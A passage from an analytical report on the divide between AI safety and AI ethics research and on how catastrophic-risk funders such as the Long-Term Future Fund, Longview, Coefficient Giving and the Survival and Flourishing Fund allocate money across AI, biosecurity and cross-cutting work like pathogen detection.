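On one measure, safety and ethics researchers do remain less connected than expected by chance. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% when the labels are random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected this way to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another randomly chosen ethics researcher.

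The bigger problem for cross-cutting work is that the safety list includes "AI misuse", "AI weaponization" and "dual-use AI", so the study can't show whether people worried about misuse work with people worried about misalignment. That is the division that matters most for pathogen detection. The instructions to the language model also excluded papers on traditional cybersecurity, which removes most work on hardened networks.

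*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of them the same ones, using a narrower definition of safety that excludes general work on reliability. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only one was mainly about biological risk. Researchers who sequence sewage evidently publish elsewhere, and it is unknown whether they have ties to AI safety researchers.

Funding patterns can't be inferred from co-authorship, because one foundation can fund two groups that never meet, and two frequent co-authors can have separate grants. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding streams among the factors that sustain the divide, but they didn't measure them. They also studied only accepted papers, so if reviewers mark down work that combines safety and ethics, researchers may be writing more of it than appears in the proceedings.

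### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers instead of their bylines. They collected 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. The safety papers include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and each paper falls into one of four modes depending on whether it scores high or low on each measure.

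| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't identify whether a refusal was deliberate. A paper on the circuits inside a language model counts as disengaged if it never mentions ethics, even though ethics may have been irrelevant to its topic. The boundaries of the rarer modes are also unclear. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with the model only modestly at first, and agreement rose after they had read its explanations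 and changed some of their own scores. Still, strikingly few papers, only 32, set out to discredit the other field, and the quarrel is much more prominent in the press than in the research.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but they often want different things from this research. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what a model is doing.

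Audits and incident reporting come closest to turning a shared research problem into a cross-cutting intervention. An outside auditor with the authority to inspect a company's model could test it for racial bias, assistance with weapons and signs of deception. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that public oversight, the theme that covers both measures, came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do.

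Ethics researchers do study auditing, which is the main topic of 178 ethics papers and only 13 safety papers in Silva's classification. Auditing therefore has plenty of researchers, mostly in ethics. A funder who wanted combined audits could hire from both fields, so the shortage would be of people to commission the work.

Other shared problems are poorer candidates for collaboration. On the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, while ethics researchers worry about a few companies controlling the technology. The first concern is a reason to restrict access, and the second is a reason to widen it. Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. An intervention that its designers consider cross-cutting can work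 against everyone else's goals, and specialists who decline to support it may fully understand it.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Ethics researchers keep their distance from safety partly because they object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument is that catastrophic risk takes a growing share of limited attention, talent and money that would otherwise go to present harms, and that present harms deserve these resources more because they are certain and fall mostly on people who are already badly treated.

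The argument depends mostly on the third step. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to an anti-discrimination group, but might equally have given to a malaria charity or spent the money on themselves. If little money would have moved from one cause to the other, the two communities are not really rivals, and it should be easier to ask both to support a shared project.

In Silva's counts, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, while their number rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety therefore seems to have taken its share mostly from machine-learning research outside both fields. But the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the general machine-learning and language conferences, and nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown if safety research had not.

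Silva's objection is more about who decides what counts as safety than about money. AI companies publish frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities will trigger extra safeguards. Most include no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract. Silva acknowledges that the classification puts most papers on social bias under ethics, so this result partly follows from how the papers were labeled. By a separate measure that doesn't depend on those labels, only three of 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

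The most direct test of whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

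Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. There was some evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple tests). The third, larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

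The study's experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias. They don't prove that the distraction claim is false, although a blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, treats them as proof. A foundation's board has a fixed budget and a minister has limited time, so either could care about present harms as much as before and still devote less money or time to them.

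Public opinion matters more for the political half of the claim, that cross-cutting measures lack a constituency. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, a campaign for incident reporting would do better to lead with harms that voters recognize, even if its backers worry more about runaway agents.

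Engineers complain in turn that ethics recommendations are hard to put into practice. The complaint has some merit for the more theoretical work, but over two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva's classification use automated metrics, and hundreds of them are about fairness in how systems allocate things like loans or jobs. Some ethics recommendations, such as a right to appeal against an automated decision, are meant for legislatures rather than engineers.

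### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Calls to bring the two groups together predate the network studies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised a paper that attributed much of the quarrel to loose use of "near-term" and "long-term", and warned that the divide stops researchers from noticing useful work by the other side.

The most practical proposal is in *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), which borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who disagree about principles set them aside and agree on a particular action. Stix and Maas recommend this when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

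They expect policymakers to listen more to a united community than to a divided one, and cite two historical cases. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, while a public feud in 2003 left nanotechnology researchers with less influence over government policy on their field. These cases are suggestive, but the treaty also depended on both superpowers wanting it.

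Stix and Maas name four areas where the two AI communities could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on the use of AI to manipulate people. They also cite risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that resilience to catastrophes often has near-term benefits, so people can support it for different reasons. Pathogen detection is a good example.

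Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. They therefore want each agreement tied to a specific policy.

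Even a specific agreement doesn't settle who pays. The three funders in the earlier example all agreed that the network should exist, but each still did best if the other two paid for it. The proposal is more promising for lobbying, where allies only need to ask for the same thing and taxpayers pay for it.

Stix and Maas give only one working example from AI, which is military AI. Activists, lawyers and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, had cooperated on it for years despite different concerns. Roytburg and Miller point to broad support for a moratorium on AI research in 2023, but backing such a call takes much less effort than running a campaign together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now gives the two fields a shared conference, though Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends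 to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Outside AI, the microbiologists' letter to Congress about wastewater testing comes close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, since its signatories presumably had different reasons for requesting the same programme and the same amount of money.

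## Two donor funds covering several catastrophic risks that closed in 2026

Donors who want to reduce catastrophic risk without choosing a single threat can give to a pooled fund, where grantmakers allocate money from several donors. Two such funds that could pay for work on AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons announced in 2026 that they would close, while funds for single threats continued. This is roughly what one would expect if broad work had no champion, but the funds' earlier grants and their managers' reasons for closing complicate that explanation.

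### What the two funds paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money. By the time the fund closed in August 2026, EA Funds had counted over 820 grants from it worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Most were for small, early or speculative projects, and many organisations got their first funding from them. The managers worked on the fund part-time and mostly ran organisations or did research, on the theory that people who do such work are good judges of it.

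Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 for donors of any size. The fund granted over $3.5 million. According to Longview's November 2025 appeal, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, it received $1.5 million that year from 2,171 donors, about $690 each. The fund was a small part of Longview's work, as Longview directed over $50 million in the same year.

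Both funds spent most of their money on AI. The largest grant that Longview Philanthropy listed for the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2024 gave $733,000, more than half of the year's total, to six European groups working on the EU's AI Act. The fund also gave $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks to promote non-nuclear deterrence and $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for advice on biosecurity and AI policy. By 2025, judging by the six grants that Longview Philanthropy (2025) described, the fund mostly addressed other hazards through work on AI, for example by paying for tests of whether models could speed up biological misuse.

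One of the fund's selection criteria may have pushed it in this direction. Longview asked whether a project would benefit from many small donors, which help an organisation show that it is independent of major funders and industry. That matters much more to a group lobbying on AI regulation than to a laboratory that sequences sewage.

The Long-Term Future Fund had narrowed too. A year before the closure, FJehn (2025), an applicant, wrote in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* that they could find no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. A lack of applications didn't seem to be the reason, since FJehn had sought funding for such projects and knew several others who had. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, confirmed that such grants were rare and said biosecurity grants had lately been "relatively rare" as well. FJehn suggested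 telling applicants not to bother with subjects such as nuclear weapons, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Parikh declined because the fund still supported a little work outside AI and biology.

### What replaced them

EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance. It can also make a few grants on subjects such as whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. For now, it funds biosecurity and nuclear work only where that work overlaps with AI, because its managers see fewer opportunities elsewhere in those fields and have "limited in-house expertise".

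A team that tests whether chatbots help people make pathogens would clearly qualify, but a team that sequences sewage might not, because its system works the same way whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak. This breadth makes pathogen detection cross-cutting, but also harder to fund under this rule. The team could describe its work as a defence against AI-assisted attacks, and the managers might accept that. The managers plan to publish a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and later breakdowns of grants by cause area should show how strictly they apply the rule.

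The lack of expertise may well persist. EA Funds is hiring a full-time grants associate and wants someone who knows the AI landscape well enough to have their own views on it. That makes sense for an AI fund, but the new associate may not be able to judge a sequencing proposal either.

The old fund had about $3.7 million left. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh assigned about $2.8 million to existing applications and similar projects, mostly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Transformative AI Fund*, calls that transfer a positive signal because the old managers could have granted the money themselves.

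Longview Philanthropy planned a last grant round and a final report for the Emerging Challenges Fund in late 2026, but had not posted the report on the fund's page by 21 November. It has not replaced the fund, though it still runs separate funds for AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering gifts above $100,000.

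Longview has directed its small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, run by Giving What We Can, which recommends funds and runs a platform for donating to them. But the Risks and Resilience Fund had itself relied on the two closing funds since 2023. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight other possible evaluators (organisations that investigate projects and decide where to give). Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for assessment.

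The low figure of one in eight measures how many evaluators were ready in 2026. A new fund with no grants to examine cannot be ready, however good its plans are. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation, which Giving What We Can expects to do in early 2027. The charity hasn't said how many of the eight cover more than one hazard, so the count is poor evidence that broad funds are scarce.

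Donors are worse off in the meantime. Gifts that arrived before October 2026 still go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. Giving What We Can aims to finish assessing the nuclear fund by December and will probably send it a share of later gifts if the result is good. It plans to hold the rest until it completes the 2027 evaluations, because it wants to serve people with different views on which risks matter most. If it finds nothing suitable, its researchers expect to choose projects directly.

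### Why the managers stopped

Longview Philanthropy's closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026), explains that a public, cross-cause fund takes sustained time and attention to run well, and that Longview's comparative advantage is advising major donors. The second point is easy to believe, because the 2,171 people who gave in 2025 contributed about as much as fifteen donors giving $100,000 each, and fifteen people are easier to keep informed. This would be a good reason to close a public fund even if it covered only AI.

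Longview Philanthropy has grantmaking programmes for AI and nuclear risks but none for biological threats. Its Emerging Challenges Fund had four managers: the chief executive, two people from the nuclear programme and one from the AI programme. All four had other responsibilities, and three each worked mainly on one hazard. Nobody outside Longview knows how they divided their time, but a fund run this way is likely to be the first thing its managers drop when they get busy.

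Longview also hasn't given up on small donors altogether. Giving What We Can already lists the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund on its platform and will recommend it if the assessment goes well. A single-hazard fund may therefore stay open to the public after the broad one closed. This suggests breadth was part of the problem, though the nuclear fund is also simpler to run because one team can manage it and another organisation can deal with the donors.

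The small donors fit Mancur Olson's account of large groups. Someone who gave $690 had little reason to organise a campaign to save the fund, while an unhappy major donor can telephone Longview. But 2,000 small donors to an AI fund would have been just as scattered. Small donors would have lacked influence over Longview whatever the fund covered.

Parikh gives several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund and stresses that the other managers may not share all of them. When the fund started, few other funders made AI safety grants, but several now make many. He and his colleagues also thought their other work would do more good. He doubts that full-time grantmaking gives people enough contact with real projects to form deep views about them. The grants he found most exciting, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy, often created legal or reputational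 risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the centre's operations. He calls this a reasonable compromise for the centre, but he does not want to make it himself.

These reasons for closing have little to do with how many hazards the fund covered, and could also have led a fund that had only ever supported AI safety to close. Parikh treats the arrival of other AI funders as a reason to stop. If he had seen the fund mainly as a way to support work on neglected risks, their arrival would have been a reason to move money into pathogens and nuclear weapons. He acknowledges in a footnote that the fund had a broad remit but had become "mostly focused on AI risk" over the last few years, so most of the loss to other fields came before the closure.

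The reason the fund narrowed matters more. Its remit let the managers count benefits against every catastrophic threat, so they didn't need to reject any project as outside their area. Parikh told FJehn that they looked at a range of fields and funded what seemed most promising. They resemble the funder in the numerical example that cares about all the threats but cares most about one. This counts against the idea that divided remits are to blame. The managers may have been right about the projects. The rejected applications also may not have been cross-cutting, since many of the neglected risks on FJehn's list call for threat-specific work, such as tracking asteroids. Parikh offered to check whether the mix of applications differed much from the mix of grants, which would help distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of proposals.

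The staff's specialization could still have affected the outcome. The fund relied on people who spent most of their time on the sort of work it supported, so as that work became mostly AI safety, the staff's expertise presumably shifted the same way. A manager who knows a dozen promising AI researchers and no virologists will tend to find the AI projects more promising, even if she tries to be fair.

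The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on catastrophic risks, stayed open but narrowed its focus. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations the fund recommended that year by their recent work. About 86% of the roughly $34 million went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and less than 1% to other catastrophic risks. The analyst's impression is that resilience to all hazards once received a larger share and that advances in AI caused the shift, but the post has no comparable figures for earlier years.

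The prospect of new donations may also favour AI. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, with much of the early money going towards a good transition to advanced AI. A new fund that hopes to attract these donors has a reason to put AI in its name. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI safety has wealthy donors that general resilience lacks.

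### Broad funds and cross-cutting projects

A fund that covers several hazards could still support no cross-cutting interventions, for example by giving half its money to research on deceptive models and the other half to talks on nuclear arms control. A single-hazard fund can support a cross-cutting intervention whenever it is good value against the fund's own hazard.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited proposals for work to prevent engineered biological threats and to improve the response if prevention fails. The first applications were due in May, about three months before the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The call mentions both people who use AI to make weapons and the danger from increasingly capable AI systems themselves. The managers of Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund also consider proposals on "civilizational resilience", though it isn't one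 of their main areas.

The closed funds were also too small to support the larger projects. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant for faster pathogen detection is about half of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Small funds matter more when a project is starting. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that organisations need such grants before they can apply for larger ones. An inventor with an early idea for a better mask and no connection to AI now has one fewer possible source for that first grant, although recent experience suggests that such applicants never had a very good chance of getting one from these funds.

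Cross-cutting projects still have a potential champion in Founders Pledge. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* remains open and made three grants in October 2026, two concerning conflict in space and one for talks on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. In Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund's managers describe an "all-hazards approach" that picks up opportunities missed by funds for AI or biology alone. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* sets aside some money for work outside its main areas, such as resilience across hazards and "threat-agnostic detection and response".

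Donors seem to like the idea, since the fund received $8.25 million in 2025, more than twice what the Emerging Challenges Fund granted in its four years. Of this, $1.68 million went to ten projects, with over half of that going to unofficial diplomacy between rival powers. The largest grant, $400,000, supported research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, the right-of-boom work that most nuclear funders avoid. None of the ten grants was for detecting pathogens or protecting people from them.

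It has also paid for coordination that many organisations need and none could easily buy alone. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the researcher Sammy Martin describes a $301,600 grant to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. Other organisations had started two of the groups but handed them over because they couldn't keep them going. This is close to the three funders' shared network, except that an outside funder is paying for it.

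Funders can also share costs directly. In 2025, Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders set up a consortium for nuclear work. Agreement was presumably easier because all the members wanted to reduce the same danger. The first round drew nearly 500 applications. The members judged over $68 million worth of proposals promising but could fund only about 8% of that amount, awarding $5.4 million to 12 projects. Threat-specific projects are therefore also short of money, at least in the nuclear field.

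The Founders Pledge fund, by contrast, still held about $7.5 million in early December 2025. Its managers attributed the balance to strong donations late in the year and planned to spend it over the following quarters. The fund could have paid for a modest detection project in 2025 if its managers had found one they liked.

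## How the largest AI safety funders divide their money

AI safety has something fairly close to a single large funder that worries about every threat, which would solve the problem if division among funders were its only cause. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform where donors pick projects in public, Coefficient plans to give about $1 billion to reduce catastrophic risks in 2026. The next largest funder on the list, the OpenAI Foundation, may give about a quarter as much.

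### Coefficient Giving's three funds

Coefficient has a fund for AI, a fund for biosecurity, and a third fund for work on catastrophic risks that falls outside both.

| Fund | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI | $324.3 million (189 grants) | $240.6 million (75 grants) |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | $85.0 million (43 grants) | $46.3 million (13 grants) |
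| Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | $65 million | Over $150 million |

The biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a progress report from September. The other figures come from Manifund's mid-October tally of Coefficient's public grant lists.

By Coefficient's own count, which differs from the public lists, its spending on technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Its biosecurity spending rose from $30 million to $65 million, staying at about 15% of the combined total, whereas biosecurity's share at the Long-Term Future Fund fell relative to AI's. Coefficient may have a settled view of how the two fields compare, or it may simply have raised both budgets at once.

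Much of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme consists of cross-cutting interventions. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the four parts of its plan against engineered pandemics: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of germs, detection that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. All four would help regardless of what caused the outbreak, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals showed that the programme's staff include AI systems among the possible causes.

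These measures also have a champion in Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme. Berger praises him for taking it upon himself to reduce the risk of the worst pandemics. Pathogen detection is his responsibility because he is a specialist whose budget is defined by one hazard, so specialization has helped cross-cutting work in this case.

### What the Opportunities fund buys

The third fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, is for "cross-cutting and foundational work", but "cross-cutting" has a different meaning there. The fund supports academic research and fellowships, career changes, and the growth of communities that direct people and money towards catastrophic risks, including the effective altruism movement. Its director, Eli Rose, runs Coefficient's "capacity building" team, which tries to increase the number of people working on these problems, so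 a proposal to sequence sewage would look out of place.

Good Ventures lists ten grants under global catastrophic risks from March to June 2025, worth $37.1 million in total. The training organisation BlueDot Impact received $25.6 million, and six grants totalling $10.2 million went to AI safety training, events and field-building. Two more paid for a fellowship at the University of Chicago and for winding down an education project. The remaining grant, $100,000 for "research exploration" at a non-profit called Atlas Computing, is the only one that might have paid for a cross-cutting intervention, so such interventions received at most about 0.3% of the money.

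Those ten grants are less than half of the fund's 2025 total, and the others could be different. But an older item under the same heading is similar to these ten. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* (2025) records $7.5 million for individuals changing careers between 2022 and 2025.

Training may still be the right thing to fund. Moulange mainly blamed a lack of people for how little defensive work was happening, and some BlueDot graduates will go into biosecurity. But given these figures, the $85 million cannot be counted as spending on resilience.

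### Projects that fall between teams

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, oversees all its work on catastrophic risks, so she could move money between the AI and biosecurity teams. Berger writes that Coefficient has long tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", which means shifting money towards whichever fund would do the most good with the next dollar, until no further shift would help.

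This gets the size of each budget right, but a shared project could still look mediocre to each team unless someone added up its benefits. The biosecurity team apparently does this for outbreaks that an AI system might cause. It is less clear who would do this for a project that mainly protects computer networks and has some value against pandemics.

Berger also wants to focus less on marginal trade-offs now that nearly every fund has a growing budget. He would rather have staff take responsibility for a whole problem, find a founder and help start the missing organisation, because many of Coefficient's best grants began that way. The change is reasonable and should help cross-cutting projects that somebody at Coefficient considers their own, but it does little for the others.

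Individual grantmakers have also gained authority. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the one who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. This process is faster, but fewer people see each proposal, so someone is less likely to notice that it would also help another team.

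An applicant whose work fits none of the open programmes can submit a general application to the capacity-building team, but only if the work serves that team's goals. In September Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new organisations and could give the largest $200 million or more. Tailwind's money is clearly organised by threat, since it automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The harm is limited because the biosecurity team has its own budget, but that team's latest call for proposals had closed in May.

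Any gaps might instead come from a shortage of staff time, which Coefficient says is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, says that critical gaps remain for which Coefficient hasn't received good applications. Filling those gaps means working out what is missing and then recruiting someone to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than Coefficient's other grantmaking. Coefficient closed a call for proposals to make room for this work. A cross-cutting project without a team would need the same kind of help, so it could go unfunded at Coefficient even if everyone there agreed it was worth the money.

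The prediction about one large funder holds fairly well for biology, where Coefficient funds pathogen detection and protective equipment and spends more on them each year. The evidence is thin for work that belongs to no single programme. It consists of a fund whose name suggests it would support such work, but whose grants mostly pay for training.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds on behalf of wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An outside analyst estimated that about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The analyst looked at each recipient's website and assigned the recipient to one or two causes according to its work over the previous two years. The low estimate for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it. The high estimate added the full grant of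 every organisation assigned to that cause and one other. The reported percentages are the averages of the low and high estimates.

The range for biosecurity was $2.25 million to $2.88 million. Both ends match sums from the grant table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The low figure combines the $1.5 million recommended for SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA, and the $754,000 recommended for SecureBio. The high figure also includes $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $60,000 for Panoplia Laboratories. For catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, the low estimate was $30,000, the amount recommended for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe.

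The grant recommended for SecureDNA was the fourth largest of the 2025 round, which is evidence against the idea that AI funders ignore biological defences. By a rougher count, biosecurity made up about $0.6 million, or 3%, of the 2024 round, so its share probably rose in 2025. With so few recipients, one large grant can account for most of the change.

A count by hazard also can't show how much of the AI money went to cross-cutting work. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres. A law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause would apply whether the harm came from a runaway agent, a criminal's use of a chatbot or a careless product launch. Such a law is a cross-cutting intervention by the definition used here, but any count by hazard would put it under AI.

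In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. It had expected to recommend $14–28 million. The fund assigns its grant evaluators, called Recommenders, to three tracks. It created two of these in 2024 for values it considers crucial to surviving the era of AI, according to its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026). Recommenders in every track can evaluate all applications with guaranteed eligibility.

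| Source of recommendation | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Average of all Recommenders | – | $3.58 million | – | $10.40 million |

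The tracks evidently don't work like separate programmes with fixed budgets. The Freedom Track accounted for almost half of the 2026 money, about eight times the top of its estimate. In 2025 its Recommenders backed many projects with no particular connection to freedom, and the fund warned that the distinctions between tracks had become less meaningful.

### How the S-Process shares the cost of a grant

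The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly as follows:

1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people with budgets of their own. Getting one guarantees that Recommenders can consider the application in the next round.
2. Each Recommender states how much good additional money would do for each applicant. For example, the first $100,000 might be very useful, the next $100,000 half as useful, and anything after that a waste. These are called marginal utility functions.
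3. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions.
4. The donor does something similar for the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more money.
5. Software uses these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and the donor makes final adjustments.

People with different values can therefore fund the same project without agreeing on why it is good. In 2025 the evaluation group METR was due to receive $548,000: $265,000 from the Freedom Track, $192,000 from the Main Track, $15,000 from the Fairness Track, and the rest from the average of all Recommenders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, were Recommenders in the Fairness Track that year. The track recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and the same amount for a responsible AI laboratory at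 Cornell University. This arrangement is a working version of the agreements Stix and Maas recommended.

The fund creates an imaginary "Synthetic Mean Recommender" by averaging everyone's functions, with each person weighted equally. In the earlier example of three funders, each specific project was worth 12 to one funder and nothing to the other two, for an average of 4, while the shared network averaged 6. A Synthetic Mean Recommender would pick the cross-cutting network, as would a single funder who cared about all three threats.

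In practice, averaging produced no recommended funding in 2025 for SecureDNA, SecureBio, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The largest recommendations were for FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a programme for AI journalism. One possible reason is that the Main Track had already met most of the need at the larger biosecurity groups. Another is that the average reflects only the benefits that Recommenders care about, and the fund mostly picks Recommenders who know about AI.

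The S-Process also doesn't remove donors' temptation to understate a project's value and let somebody else pay. This mattered less in 2025, when all the money came from Tallinn, than it does with two donors. The fund partly addresses free riding by outsiders through matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the rankings.

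Sharing costs is also harder when one participant thinks a project would do harm. In 2026 some applications that evaluators had recommended didn't go ahead. The chief executive of the company that runs the rounds admitted the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty". The company asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect people disputed.

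### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, offers a similar process to a larger group of donors. The launch list for the first round included Tallinn, Moskovitz, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million, which discourages free riding. The other tentative pledges came to about $14 million.

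Part-time evaluators assess the applications, and funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. Invited "direct grantors" can fund a project immediately and get the money back from what the next round allocates to that project. Lightcone Commons aims to run a round every month, which would help projects that can't survive a long wait between funders.

According to the site, the first round is expected to grant about $45 million, three times the low end of the original estimate. The site had not published a list of grants as of 1 November, so it is not yet clear whether pathogen detection or incident reporting received much money. Many of the fifteen confirmed evaluators are known for their work on AI. They may be open to other subjects, but the process can share a project's cost only if some of them understand and like the project.

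The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports its 2026 results by track rather than cause, so they don't show how much each cause received. The fund also added three smaller rounds that year, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none on pandemic preparedness or general resilience.

### Funders with broader remits

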